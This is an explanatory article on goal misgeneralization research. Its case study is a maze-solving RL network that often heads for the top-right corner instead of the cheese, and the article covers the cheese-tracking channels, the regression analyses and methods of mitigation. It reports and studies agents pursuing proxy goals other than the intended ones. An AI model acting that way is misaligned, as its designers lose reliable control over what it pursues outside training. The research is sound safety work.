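# Cheese-tracking channels and the top-right-corner bias in a maze-solving neural network

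## The maze agent and the parts of its network

A small neural network that steers a cartoon mouse through mazes has become a test case in AI safety for studying what a trained system pursues in situations its training didn't include. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained the network to reach a piece of cheese that always lay within the 5×5 squares in the top-right corner. When the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse sometimes reaches it, sometimes heads for the corner and sometimes ends up at neither. *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, a forum post by Turner and colleagues (2023), shows a maze with the cheese towards the bottom left, where the mouse comes within three squares of the cheese and carries on to the top-right corner. This is an example of *goal misgeneralization*, in which a trained agent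 stays competent in new situations but pursues something other than what its designers intended.

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined a layer about halfway through the network. They found that in eleven of its 128 grids of numbers, the positive numbers are at the cheese's location. Changing a single number in one of these grids often sends the mouse to a spot the experimenter chooses, though this works less well far from the route to the top-right corner. They also recorded how the presence of cheese changes the numbers at this layer, and when they subtracted that change, the mouse mostly ignored the cheese. A later forum post, *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, reports that many grids near the end of the network each signal one direction, and that these signals often point along the path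 to the corner when the cheese lies outside the region used in training. Readers of the early results disagreed about whether the eleven grids are part of a motive for seeking cheese or only record where the cheese is.

Langosco and colleagues presented the first of the two main papers at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2022. The second, by Mini and colleagues, is a preprint from October 2023 marked "under review". In July 2025 its entry on the preprint server still listed only the original version and no journal or conference, so its figures are best read as the team's own results, although the code and data are public.

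### Policies, rewards and convolutional layers

A *policy* is a rule that takes what an agent sees and returns a probability for each possible move. The agent picks its move at random according to those probabilities, so the mouse may move differently from the same square on different runs. Here the policy is a neural network, called a *policy network*, which computes the probabilities from an image through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. One run of this computation is a *forward pass*. It uses the network's *parameters*, which are numbers that training adjusts and then leaves fixed, and produces intermediate results called *activations*, which are recomputed for each image.

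A *reward* is a number that the training program issues when the agent does what the designers want, in this case when the mouse reaches the cheese. The network never receives that number as an input. The training program uses it to shift the parameters, so that moves which tended to lead to reward become more probable. Once training stops, reward plays no further part, and the network merely goes on turning images into probabilities. (This is worth keeping in mind whenever someone describes the mouse as "wanting" its reward.)

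A *convolutional layer* slides a set of filters, each a small patch of weights, across its input grids. At each position, it multiplies the input values by the filter's weights and adds up the products. The sums from one filter form a new grid, called a *channel*. For example, a filter with positive weights for red and green and a negative weight for blue would give a larger number over yellow cheese than over a grey wall of the same brightness. Because the same filter passes over every position, moving the cheese to the left also moves the larger number to the left.

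The last part is the *residual addition*, which adds the grids entering a pair of convolutional layers to the grids the pair outputs. If the input is x and the pair computes f(x), the result is x + f(x). The pair therefore only has to compute a correction to x, and later layers still receive what x contained unless f(x) cancels it.

### The maze

The mazes come from Procgen, a suite of small video games with randomly generated levels. The generator's starting number, called the *seed*, determines the maze, so anyone who enters seed 0 gets the same walls and the cheese in the same place. The game grid is always 25×25 squares, but the maze ranges from 3×3 to the full grid, with solid wall filling the rest.

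The generator uses Kruskal's algorithm. It starts with every cell walled off from its neighbours and removes walls in random order, skipping any wall between two cells that are already connected. The finished maze has no loops and no isolated cells, so exactly one path without backtracking joins any two squares. Several of the later measurements rely on this.

The mouse starts at the bottom left. At each step it can move up, right, down or left, or do nothing. The episode ends when it reaches the cheese. The network receives a 64×64-pixel colour image of the whole board, including walls and padding, in which each square is about two and a half pixels wide. The image is coarse, but the cheese is visible in it even when the mouse walks past.

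The network also has no memory. It responds only to the current image, so the path the mouse took to its current position doesn't affect the output.

### From image to move

The network has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers, split into three groups of five called IMPALA blocks. The name comes from an earlier DeepMind system, whose design Langosco and colleagues adapted without the parts that gave it a memory. Each block starts with a convolutional layer, followed by a pooling step that keeps the largest value in each small neighbourhood. Two residual blocks follow, each with a pair of convolutional layers and a residual addition at the end. A ReLU step before each layer in a pair sets negative numbers to zero. The pooling steps shrink the 64×64 image to a grid of 32×32 in the first block, 16×16 in the second and 8×8 in the third.

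After the third block, the network flattens its remaining numbers into one list and feeds them to fully connected layers, in which every output depends on every input. It then splits into two branches. One produces a single number, an estimate of the reward still to come, which matters only during training. The other produces the policy. It has 15 outputs even though the maze allows only five moves, because Langosco and colleagues used the same design for all their Procgen games. Three outputs stand for left, three for right, one for up and one for down, and the remaining seven all mean "do nothing". The network converts the 15 outputs into probabilities, and adding up those for the same move gives the five probabilities used in the analysis.

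Mini and colleagues ran most of their experiments at a single point in this chain, the first residual addition of the second block, which comes after eight of the 15 convolutional layers. There are 128 channels there, each a 16×16 grid, for a total of 32,768 activations. Each activation corresponds to a patch of the maze a little over one and a half squares wide, so an experimenter who edits one can target a small area but not an exact square.

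A channel at this layer still works as a rough map of the board, because each pixel of the image affects only nearby activations. A filter combines a position with its immediate neighbours, so each convolutional layer extends a pixel's influence by one position. Pooling extends it further by making each position represent a larger patch of the image. At this layer, a pixel in the corner of the image can affect only about 25 of the 256 activations in a channel, while a pixel in the middle can affect about 100 because its influence spreads in every direction. A high value at the top right of a channel therefore cannot be a response to cheese at the bottom left. Later layers widen each pixel's influence, and the fully connected layers combine information from the whole board.

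### How the network was trained

Langosco and colleagues trained 15 of these maze agents, each with the cheese placed randomly within a different-sized region in the top-right corner. The regions ranged from 1×1, which is just the corner square, to 15×15. The agent from the opening example is the 5×5 network, which Mini and colleagues mainly study. For this network, mazes with the cheese inside the top-right 5×5 region are *in distribution*, and mazes with the cheese elsewhere are *out of distribution*.

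The training method was proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard technique in reinforcement learning. The program lets the current network play for a while, then compares the results with the network's estimates of future reward. Moves that led to better results than estimated become more probable, and moves that led to worse ones become less probable. A limit on each update keeps a few lucky episodes from changing the policy drastically. The method discounts later rewards by a factor of 0.999 per step, so cheese 100 steps away is worth about 90 per cent as much as cheese within reach. This discount favours short routes through the maze, but gives no advantage to being close to the cheese in a straight line across the walls.

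Training ran for 200 million steps over 100,000 generated mazes, an average of 2,000 steps per maze, and took about 30 hours on one graphics processor.

Sources differ on the reward for reaching the cheese. Mini and colleagues put it at +10, but one of them has elsewhere given +1. The original training paper gives a reward of 10 for the coin in CoinRun, another Procgen game, but no separate figure for the cheese. The +10 figure is better supported, because when Ulisse Mini trained a fresh copy of the 5×5 network, its average reward per episode levelled off at 10, as expected if every success earned +10. The difference matters little, because Langosco and colleagues normalized rewards during training, meaning that the program rescaled them to a standard size before learning from them. This would have largely removed the effect of a constant factor of ten.

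### Decision squares and vector fields

Only one path joins any two squares of the maze, so the routes from the start to the cheese and to the top-right corner run together for a stretch and then separate permanently. The square where they separate is the *decision square*, and the mouse's move there shows which destination it is heading for. Some mazes have no decision square because the cheese lies on the route to the corner, so a mouse heading for the corner would reach the cheese anyway. Mini and colleagues exclude those mazes when they compute how often the agent chooses one destination over the other.

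A single run is an unreliable way to judge a policy, because the moves are randomly sampled and the mouse visits only part of the maze. Mini and colleagues therefore place the mouse on every free square in turn, run a forward pass for each position, and draw an arrow there. The arrow's horizontal component is the probability of moving right minus the probability of moving left, and its vertical component is up minus down. The map of arrows is a *vector field*. It is possible only because the network has no memory, so the probabilities at each square don't depend on how the mouse got there.

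Suppose that at a decision square, the path up leads to the cheese and the path right leads to the corner. The network assigns 0.55 to up, 0.30 to right, and 0.05 each to left, down and doing nothing. The arrow is then (0.30 − 0.05, 0.55 − 0.05) = (0.25, 0.50), which points mostly up, towards the cheese, and partly right. An experimenter then edits some activations, which changes the probabilities to 0.10 for up and 0.75 for right and leaves the others the same. The new arrow is (0.70, 0.05). Subtracting the old arrow from the new one gives the edit's effect at this square, (0.45, −0.45), which points away from the cheese and towards the corner. Repeating this subtraction at every square gives a second map, which shows where the edit changed the policy.

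The arrows lose information because they reduce five probabilities to two numbers. A square with no visible arrow might be one where the mouse will almost certainly stand still, or one where it is equally likely to go left or right. To measure how strongly their activation differences change the agent's choice, Mini and colleagues use the probabilities themselves. At the decision square, they compare the probability of the first step towards the cheese with and without the edit.

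## Training with the cheese in one corner

Langosco and colleagues first trained the mouse with the cheese always in the top-right square, the smallest possible region. When they then put the cheese at random places in new mazes, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner. It could still solve mazes, since it reached the corner through unfamiliar layouts. *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021), a forum post published a year before the conference paper, gave an early account of this work, using the term "objective robustness failure" for what became "goal misgeneralization".

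### Two ways to fail

An agent can do badly in a new situation because it no longer does anything useful there. Langosco and colleagues call this a capability generalization failure. In their conference slides, they illustrate it with an agent whose view of the game they corrupted by changing the contrast. They consider goal misgeneralization more dangerous, because a competent agent can use its abilities to bring about arbitrarily bad states, while an incompetent one can only cause accidents.

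Their formal definition compares two explanations of a trajectory τ, the sequence of positions and moves in one run. One explanation is that an "agent" with some goal R produced it. The other is that a "device" produced it, meaning a fixed rule d that maps what is in view to a move and has no goal. Nobody knows in advance which goal or which rule to consider, so Langosco and colleagues average over all of them, with prior weights η:

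p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p_agt(τ | R) · η_agt(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p_dev(τ | d) · η_dev(d)

A policy misgeneralizes its goal if it earns low reward in the test environment and p_agt(τ) is greater than p_dev(τ), on average, for its trajectories there. For the mouse, this means that it doesn't collect the reward, but assuming it has a destination predicts its path better than assuming it follows a set of reflexes. The probability of each candidate goal R is proportional to p_agt(τ | R) · η_agt(R), so in principle one can also infer which destination the mouse is pursuing.

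They checked the definition on a 20×20 grid, where the possible goals were the accessible squares and the devices were rules that respond to the type of cell just ahead. They generated the trajectories themselves instead of taking them from trained networks. They used shortest paths to the goal's old square to imitate goal misgeneralization, and 50 random steps to imitate a capability failure, except that a random path that crossed one memorized route followed it to the end. The calculated probability that an agent produced the path was 0.9999 for the first kind and 0.07 for the second. Paths that correctly went to the moved goal also scored 0.9999, which is why the definition needs the separate condition about low reward.

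This is a fairly easy test because the trajectories were clean examples of the categories the method had to tell apart. Langosco and colleagues didn't carry out the calculation for their maze networks, and they concede that useful priors over goals are hard to define and that the sums quickly become intractable in larger environments. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) calls the definition "semi-formal" because it doesn't specify what counts as low reward. The 5×5 network reaches the cheese in only some mazes, so whether its average reward is "low" depends on that unspecified threshold.

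### Widening the region

In their main maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues tested their 15 agents on mazes with the cheese anywhere, to see how the size of the training region affected performance. (The caption of their plot gives region sizes from 1 to 16, which is one more size than there are agents.) They plotted the results but gave no table of failure rates. They report that performance improves as the region grows, but that the agent keeps using location as a stand-in for the cheese "until the region is quite large". They found this somewhat surprising, since the corner is an imperfect guide to where the cheese is in every region bigger than one square.

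This measure overstates how often the mouse seeks the cheese, because a mouse that ignores the cheese will still collect it whenever it lies on the way to the corner, and those runs count as successes.

The same team checked for this kind of luck in an experiment with CoinRun, a platform game. They trained an agent with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level, and in testing it generally ran past coins placed elsewhere and continued to the end. When they placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels, the agent did far better.

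As a check, Langosco and colleagues estimated how often an agent would run into an invisible coin by accident. *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023) gives an idea of how large this correction can be. Its standard agent, trained with the coin on the right, collected randomly placed coins in 59.13 per cent of levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for the baseline agent. Langosco and colleagues report no such baseline for the maze, so the low end of their curve probably makes the agents trained on small regions look better than they are.

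The amount of variation needed seems to depend on the game. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the CoinRun experiment with a widening range of coin positions. An agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20 per cent of the level went on to collect coins anywhere in it. The maze agents needed the cheese to be spread much more thoroughly than this result suggests.

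### Why the training mazes are ambiguous

With a 1×1 region, the cheese is in the top-right corner square of every training maze. Only one path leads there, so a mouse that seeks cheese and a mouse that seeks the corner make the same moves and earn the same reward. PPO adjusts the network according to reward alone, and the reward here doesn't favour either policy. The network doesn't need to detect the cheese to reach it, because the walls show where the corner is.

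Which goal the network learns then depends on its *inductive bias*, its tendency to learn some solutions more readily than others that fit the training equally well. Langosco and colleagues expect a network to learn a proxy (a substitute goal that goes along with the intended one during training) instead of the intended goal when the proxy relies on simpler features or offers more frequent feedback. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves a general lemma that training in an environment that is ambiguous between goals may result in goal misgeneralization, but the lemma doesn't establish how often this happens.

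A 5×5 region removes part of the ambiguity. Training now penalizes a mouse that heads for the extreme corner and stays there, because it misses the cheese in many mazes. But a policy can still do well by heading for the top-right region and turning towards the cheese only once it is close. If the cheese is 60 steps from the start and the path to it splits from the path to the corner after 54, only the last six moves depend on where the cheese is. The policy gets those right, so it earns full reward on this maze without having learned anything about cheese at the bottom left.

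Some mazes in training with the 5×5 cheese region are more informative. Two squares on either side of a wall can be far apart along the path, so the decision square sometimes lies well outside the region, and the mouse must take account of the cheese early. Small mazes also help, because the region covers the whole of any maze that is 5×5 or smaller if it is counted from the maze's own corner, as seems necessary for the cheese to be reachable. Training therefore contains some pressure to seek cheese at a distance, but not much in the large mazes where the mouse goes astray in later tests.

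### Choosing better training mazes

If ambiguous mazes are the problem, an obvious remedy is to add unambiguous ones. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, worked out how many are needed. They call a maze *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal. A maze is *distinguishing* if some policy that is optimal for the proxy does substantially worse at the true goal. If the proxy is "go to the corner", every maze in the 1×1 training set is non-distinguishing.

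Their first theorem explains why a handful of distinguishing mazes may not be enough. Let α be the share of such mazes in training, and scale rewards so that the return on a maze lies between 0 and 1. A policy that pursues the proxy everywhere loses at most α on average. Real training finds policies that are only approximately optimal, say within ε of the best average return. If α is no greater than ε, the corner-seeker falls within that tolerance. For example, if the cheese is away from the corner in 1 per cent of mazes and training tolerates a shortfall of 2 per cent, a mouse that never looks for cheese is an acceptable result. (The theorem establishes that this policy is permitted. Whether training actually finds it depends, again, on inductive bias.)

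They propose instead to minimize worst-case *regret*, the gap between the return a policy gets on a maze and the best return possible there. A corner-seeking mouse has almost no regret when the cheese is in the corner and a lot when the cheese is reachable elsewhere. An adversary that picks the mazes with the most regret will therefore keep picking those where the mouse goes to the wrong place. Their second theorem is that a policy within ε of the smallest achievable worst-case regret is within ε of the best possible return on any mix of the mazes the adversary can choose.

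They tested this on a task called Cheese in the Corner, modelled on Langosco and colleagues' maze. In this version, the corner is the top-left one, the grid is always 13×13, and the walls are random blocks, so several routes may lead to the same square. The network receives a grid of yes/no values with a separate layer for the cheese, whereas Langosco and colleagues' network receives a coarse colour image. Most training mazes had the cheese exactly in the corner, and a share α had it in a random position. With ordinary training on a fixed mix, the mouse kept misgeneralizing until α reached about 10 per cent. Because the cheese has its own input layer, difficulty detecting it can't explain the misgeneralization.

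The regret-based methods did better. One stores the mazes on which the agent falls furthest short of the best possible return and trains on them again, and another also makes altered copies of these mazes. All the versions tested on Cheese in the Corner generalized correctly with α at 1 per cent, and some did so at lower values. The strongest version worked in all three games tested, even when only one maze in 100,000 was distinguishing, but it had the unusual advantage of being given the exact best return for each maze by a separate algorithm. When the method had to estimate that return from the agent's own past results, it did worse than ordinary training in one game, where the agent collects keys but earns reward only for opening chests. Regret-based training also took about twice as long, and maps of performance by cheese position showed blind spots in some of the resulting agents.

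None of this helps if the designers can't produce a distinguishing maze. When α is zero, replaying old mazes achieves nothing, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues got correct generalization only by letting the method move the cheese. They also assume that the reward is reliable in distinguishing mazes. *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* reports correct generalization with a method for a harder case, in which the agent keeps learning on levels with the coin moved but gets no reward information there.

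### Colour, shape and the random seed

Retraining can change the outcome even when the training mazes come from the same generator with the same settings. The evidence comes from a second maze task by Langosco and colleagues, in which a yellow diagonal line at a random place replaced the cheese. They then tested the mouse with a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 runs, not counting mazes where the red line blocked the way. They concluded that the mouse had generalized by colour rather than shape.

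Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found a flaw in that set-up. Shrinking the picture to 64×64 pixels made the lines vanish about half the time and the gems about 20 per cent of the time, so in many runs the mouse had no red line to choose. They redrew the objects, used small 5×5 mazes without dead ends, and trained over 1,000 agents. In the first batch of 100, which differed only in the random seed for training, most still preferred the yellow gem to the red line, but several had no preference. When they swapped the red line for a green one, many agents chose the line and others still chose the gem. Nearly all of these agents were equally good at solving the maze.

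Ramanauskas and Şimşek's explanation is that an image reaches the network as separate red, green and blue values, and yellow is red plus green. An agent can learn to find a yellow line by its red values or its green values, and both work equally well in training. An agent that relies on green will then pursue a green line and appear to be choosing by shape. To test this, they trained another 100 agents on black backgrounds and gave them a choice of red and green lines. The agents split roughly evenly, and their choices accounted for a little over half of the variation in how they chose between the yellow gem and the red line (R² = 0.56). This is decent support for the explanation, but it leaves much of the variation unexplained. Agents trained on a red line against black had only one colour value to use, yet they still divided about evenly between a yellow line and a red gem. Ramanauskas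 and Şimşek say they can't explain this.

They also trained 512 agents to reach a white line and found some very odd ones. Only one of the 512 strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. A single network may therefore not be typical of others trained the same way. Langosco and colleagues report that their agents' misgeneralization is consistent across several seeds, so the pull of the corner is probably not an accident of one run. But the exact balance between cheese and corner in the 5×5 network might well be different in a retrained copy.

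Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, looked for patterns in this variety. They trained 108 agents to reach objects of a given colour and shape in 8×8 mazes, some on one object and some on two in succession, and tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects. For each agent, they used some of the pairs to give every object a score. In about 90 per cent of the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often, even though the agents had never been trained to rank these objects. Preferences from the first stage of training persisted after the second, and an existing preference for one feature made it harder for the agent to acquire new preferences. A simple model of how training changes the value of each feature also predicted much of an agent's behaviour from its training history.

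In their agents, shape usually mattered more than colour, the reverse of what Langosco and colleagues saw. The vanishing lines can explain only part of the disagreement, because colour still tended to matter more after Ramanauskas and Şimşek made the shapes clearly visible. The studies differ in their networks, backgrounds and objects, and nobody has yet identified which difference is responsible.

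### Different causes of the same route

Experiments like these show clearly how training conditions affect behaviour. When the experimenters widen the region or change the seed and the mouse goes somewhere else, they know what caused the change. They learn much less about what the network represents, because different internal processes can produce the same route.

Langosco and colleagues ran into this problem with CoinRun, where "go to the wall at the end" and "keep moving right" lead to identical runs in an ordinary level. When they made the wall permeable, the agent passed through and kept moving right in all 114 runs that reached it, although the network's estimate of future reward had peaked just before the wall. With the solid wall, the estimate was highest at the wall whether or not a coin was there, which could have suggested that the agent was trying to reach the wall. Langosco and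 colleagues also stress that their results don't demonstrate *mesa-optimization*, in which a network learns an internal process of searching for ways to achieve an objective.

When a mouse walks past the cheese, its network may have no activations that track the cheese, or it may represent the cheese's position accurately but give it too little weight in choosing a move. In either case, the mouse would end up in the corner and get the same score on mazes with the cheese moved.

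## When the agent goes to the cheese and when to the corner

Even when the cheese lies off the route to the corner, the 5×5 network usually reaches it. Mini and colleagues drew 10,000 random seeds, ran the mouse once in each maze and recorded whether it got the cheese. They discarded mazes without a decision square, and also those with the cheese in the top-right region, because they wanted to see how the network behaves out of distribution. This left 5,239 runs, and the mouse reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of them. (An earlier account by the team gives the same count after discarding only the mazes without a decision square, so some in-distribution mazes may still be in the sample.)

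Mini and colleagues wanted to know whether features of the maze predict if the mouse goes to the cheese or to the corner. If the mouse picked its destination by chance, the layout wouldn't help predict where it would go.

### A formula with three distances

They used logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of factors into a probability. Their final version has three factors:

- *a*, the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right square of the maze
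- *b*, the walking distance from the decision square to the cheese, counted in steps
- *c*, the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese

The formula is:

z = 1.355 − 1.405a − 0.577b − 0.516c

P(mouse reaches the cheese) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

All three coefficients are negative, so a greater distance of any kind makes the mouse less likely to get the cheese. The fitting method makes the recorded outcomes as probable as possible while penalizing large coefficients. This penalty, called ℓ1 regularization, can set the coefficient of a weak factor to exactly zero. Mini and colleagues fitted the formula to 80 per cent of the runs, used it to predict the other 20 per cent, and repeated this for ten random splits. On average, 82.4 per cent of the predictions were correct.

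Always guessing "cheese" would be right 71.4 per cent of the time, so that is the baseline. Predicting from the three distances cuts the error rate from 28.6 to 17.6 per cent, which removes a little under four errors in ten. Some of the remaining errors are unavoidable, because even someone who knew the policy's probabilities exactly would sometimes guess a run wrong. Mini and colleagues don't estimate how much of the error comes from this.

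The units of the distances aren't given either, but they can't be squares of the maze. Suppose the cheese is just outside the top-right region, five squares from the corner, and one step from the decision square, which is about as favourable as an out-of-distribution maze can be. With distances in squares, z would be 1.355 − 7.025 − 0.577 − 0.516 = −6.763, and the mouse would have about a 0.1 per cent chance of reaching the cheese. That is incompatible with a success rate of 71.4 per cent.

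They almost certainly standardized the factors, which means subtracting the average from each distance and dividing by the standard deviation. A value of 0 is then an average distance, and 1 is one standard deviation above average. If so, a maze where all three distances are average has z = 1.355 and a probability of 80 per cent, which is much more plausible.

Now take a maze where the cheese is one standard deviation farther from the corner than average, and half a standard deviation farther than average from the decision square on both measures. The formula gives:

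z = 1.355 − (1.405 × 1) − (0.577 × 0.5) − (0.516 × 0.5) ≈ −0.60

The probability that the mouse will reach the cheese is about 36 per cent, so the prediction is that it will miss. If the cheese were at an average distance from the corner and everything else stayed the same, z would be about 0.81 and the probability 69 per cent, so the prediction would change to reaching the cheese.

### The distance from the cheese to the corner

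The distance from the cheese to the top-right corner has the largest coefficient, and two mazes in the team's forum post illustrate its effect. In one, as Mini and colleagues describe, the mouse makes a four-step detour on its way to the top right to pick up the cheese. In the other, the mouse ignores cheese that is only two steps away, near the start in the bottom left. The ignored cheese is also closer in a straight line, at 2 squares compared with about 2.8. The mouse's distance from the cheese, whether in steps or in a straight line, can't explain why the mouse ignored it, but the cheese's distance from the corner can. The team chose these mazes as an illustration, so they are weak evidence on their own.

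After readers asked about this factor, the team plotted how often the mouse found the cheese against the cheese's horizontal and vertical offset from the corner. The mouse always found the cheese in the 5×5 patch used in training. Outside that patch, success was clearly related to offset, but not linearly, so a single coefficient describes the relationship only roughly.

Cheese can be far from the corner only in a large maze, so the distance from cheese to corner is partly a measure of maze size, which the regression didn't include. Some of the apparent effect of the corner could therefore come from other features of large mazes, such as longer routes with more junctions.

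### From four factors to three

The team's first analysis had four factors. After watching videos of the mouse, they suspected that three distances matter: from the decision square to the cheese, from the decision square to the corner, and from the cheese to the corner. They could measure each in steps or in a straight line, and "the corner" could mean the top-right square or the whole 5×5 region. This gave them ten distances, and they added the cheese's distance from the bottom left of the full 25×25 grid.

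The team fitted a regression to 8,000 mazes, tested it on another 2,000, and kept the four factors whose removal made its predictions noticeably worse. The regression was 83.3 per cent accurate, compared with 69.1 per cent for always guessing "cheese". One of the four factors was the straight-line distance from the decision square to the top-right region. Its coefficient was +1.326, so the mouse was more likely to go for the cheese when the decision square was farther from the region. The team had expected the opposite, because decision squares near the region more closely resemble those in training, and said they were confused by the result.

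Dan Braun, a reader of Mini and colleagues' post, warned them not to put much faith in the coefficients of correlated factors, because even the signs may be misleading. This problem is called multicollinearity. If two factors nearly always rise and fall together, the data contain few cases that show which of them matters. The regression can give one a large negative coefficient and the other a positive one to compensate, and a slightly different sample can produce very different coefficients.

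In response, the team ran several tests, including a separate regression for each of the 11 factors. Six of these regressions beat the 71.4 per cent accuracy of always guessing "cheese", with accuracies from 73.2 to 77.5 per cent, and all six had negative coefficients. The regression on the factor with the puzzling sign was 70.8 per cent accurate, slightly below that baseline. Regressions on the other three measures of how far the decision square is from the corner also fell below it.

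For the six successful factors, they calculated the *variance inflation factor*, which measures how much a factor's correlation with the others increases the uncertainty in its coefficient. If R² is the share of a factor's variation that the other factors can predict, then:

VIF = 1 / (1 − R²)

Values above 4 are a common warning sign, and all six factors exceeded 4. The highest was 107.96, for the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right square. The other factors therefore predict about 99 per cent of its variation, as expected, since one of them is the distance from the cheese to the top-right *region*. The margin of error on the coefficient for the distance to the square is about ten times what it would be if the factors were unrelated.

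They then put all six factors into one regression and repeated it for 2,000 random splits of the data. Accuracy was 84.1 per cent. According to Mini and colleagues, only the three factors in the final formula kept the same sign throughout. The number of steps from the cheese to the corner, for example, had a negative coefficient on its own but averaged +1.142 when combined with the other factors. Using only the three stable factors reduced accuracy by 1.7 points.

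The reports of these tests differ in two places. For the six-factor regression, the paper gives a coefficient of +0.523 for the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese, which would make it one of the factors that flipped sign. The team's earlier account gives −0.523, so the paper is probably missing a minus sign. The paper also states that the three factors never changed sign in regressions on 200 random subsets of the factors, but a reply under the forum post mentions "a few sign flips" for the distance from the cheese to the corner. A few flips would be unsurprising in subsets that also contain the distance to the region, which is nearly the same measure.

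The team concluded that the factor with the puzzling sign was a statistical artefact and dropped it. This makes the formula easier to interpret, but it doesn't prove that the factor has no effect. A factor's sign can flip once the regression accounts for other influences, and sometimes the second sign is the informative one. Another reader suggested how that might apply here. If the mouse is less likely to go somewhere far away, a distant corner should make it more likely to choose the cheese. The puzzling factor was a straight-line distance, so it doesn't directly measure how far the mouse has to walk, but the idea is plausible and the team's tests don't rule it out.

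### Walking distance and straight-line distance

The regression suggests that the mouse responds to how close the cheese is in a straight line, even after controlling for how far it has to walk. Training gave it no direct reason to do this, since the discount on later rewards depends only on the number of steps. Mini and colleagues take this as evidence that seeing the cheese nearby makes the mouse pursue it.

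The evidence for this is thin. Removing one factor at a time from the formula, and keeping the others, gives these accuracies:

| Factors used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All three | 82.4% |
| Without cheese-to-corner distance | 75.9% |
| Without walking distance to the cheese | 81.9% |
| Without straight-line distance to the cheese | 81.7% |

Dropping the distance from cheese to corner from the regression lowers its accuracy by 6.5 points, while dropping the straight-line distance to the cheese lowers it by only 0.7, or roughly seven mazes in a test set of about 1,050. The distance from cheese to corner predicts 77.3 per cent of outcomes by itself, and adding either distance to the cheese raises this to nearly 82 per cent. Adding the other as well contributes very little, as one would expect from two factors with a correlation of 0.886. The regression shows that closeness to the cheese matters,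 but gives little evidence about which kind of closeness.

On these figures, walking distance looks no better supported than straight-line distance, since dropping it loses only 0.5 points. The team has more confidence in it because they also tested it by editing mazes. In the example they show, they lengthened the path from the decision square to the cheese while keeping both straight-line distances the same, and the policy became far less likely to go to the cheese.

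The edit also addresses a weakness in the regression. A longer walk gives the mouse more chances to wander off, so it might get distant cheese less often even if its initial preference were unchanged. The vector fields for the edited maze show that the preference changes at the decision square itself. Changing the straight-line distance without changing the walking distance is harder, and the team tried only a limited number of these edits, with mixed results.

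They also repeated the regressions on a second set of 10,000 runs. Most of the findings held up, but dropping the straight-line distance to the cheese from the three-factor formula no longer reduced accuracy. Turner later said he wouldn't have made this factor a headline result in the original post. The paper's main text still presents the effect with little hedging, but its appendix states only a suspicion that both distances affect the decision.

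### The same regression in other networks

Mini and colleagues also ran the three-factor regression on the other networks by Langosco and colleagues, using about 550 mazes for each. They left out the 1×1 and 2×2 networks, which didn't pursue cheese outside the top-right 5×5 squares. The coefficients for the rest were:

| Training region | Walking distance to cheese | Straight-line distance to cheese | Cheese-to-corner distance |
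|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 | −0.681 | 0.000 | −1.935 |
| 4×4 | −0.276 | −0.476 | −1.438 |
| 5×5 | −0.348 | −0.745 | −1.278 |
| 6×6 | −1.606 | −0.324 | −1.361 |
| 7×7 | −1.087 | −0.208 | −1.670 |
| 8×8 | −0.759 | −0.606 | −1.833 |
| 9×9 | −0.933 | −0.112 | −1.943 |
| 10×10 | −1.051 | −0.040 | −2.075 |
| 11×11 | −1.102 | 0.000 | −1.212 |
| 12×12 | −0.860 | 0.000 | −1.732 |
| 13×13 | −1.002 | −0.045 | −2.286 |
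| 14×14 | −0.743 | 0.150 | −1.394 |
| 15×15 | −0.663 | −0.402 | −1.726 |

Walking distance and the distance from cheese to corner have negative coefficients in all 13 networks, which is decent evidence that both patterns hold generally for networks trained this way. Even the 15×15 network does worse when the cheese is far from the corner, although in many of its training mazes the cheese could appear over most of the board.

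The effect of straight-line distance to the cheese is much less consistent across networks. Its coefficient is zero in three networks, slightly positive in one and close to zero in a few others. A zero doesn't rule out an effect, because the ℓ1 penalty removes weak factors and 550 mazes is a fairly small sample. The 5×5 network has the strongest straight-line effect of the 13, so it would be a mistake to generalize from it to the others.

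The 5×5 row also shows how unstable the coefficients are. In the full sample of 5,239 mazes, walking distance had a slightly larger coefficient than straight-line distance (−0.577 and −0.516). In this smaller sample, the straight-line coefficient is more than twice as large as the walking-distance coefficient. Mini and colleagues advise readers to rely on the signs and their stability rather than on the exact sizes, which is clearly right for these two factors.

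### Neither the cheese nor the corner

The regression predicts only whether the mouse reaches the cheese. A mouse that misses the cheese may end up somewhere other than the top-right corner, but the team at first dismissed these cases as exceptions because they expected to find two goals, getting the cheese and reaching the corner.

In their forum post, Mini and colleagues call this a mistake they had only recently noticed. In the maze from seed 0, which they used for many demonstrations, the mouse settles on the right-hand side, far below the top-right region. They found similar behaviour in several other mazes. They still think the network has some sort of top-right goal, because the mouse often goes there, especially when there is no cheese nearby. But they no longer think its behaviour is just a combination of "get the cheese" and "go to the top-right region". The paper also acknowledges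 that the mouse goes to neither place in certain mazes, but gives no count.

The formula behind the 82.4 per cent figure predicts whether the mouse gets the cheese, but it can't distinguish a mouse that goes to the corner from one that stops halfway up the right-hand side. The paper describes the result as a prediction of which of two goals the network pursues, which goes further than the recorded outcomes allow. The decision square has a similar limitation because it is defined using the route to the extreme corner. If the mouse is heading somewhere else, its path may separate from the path to the cheese at a different square.

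### What the correlations leave open

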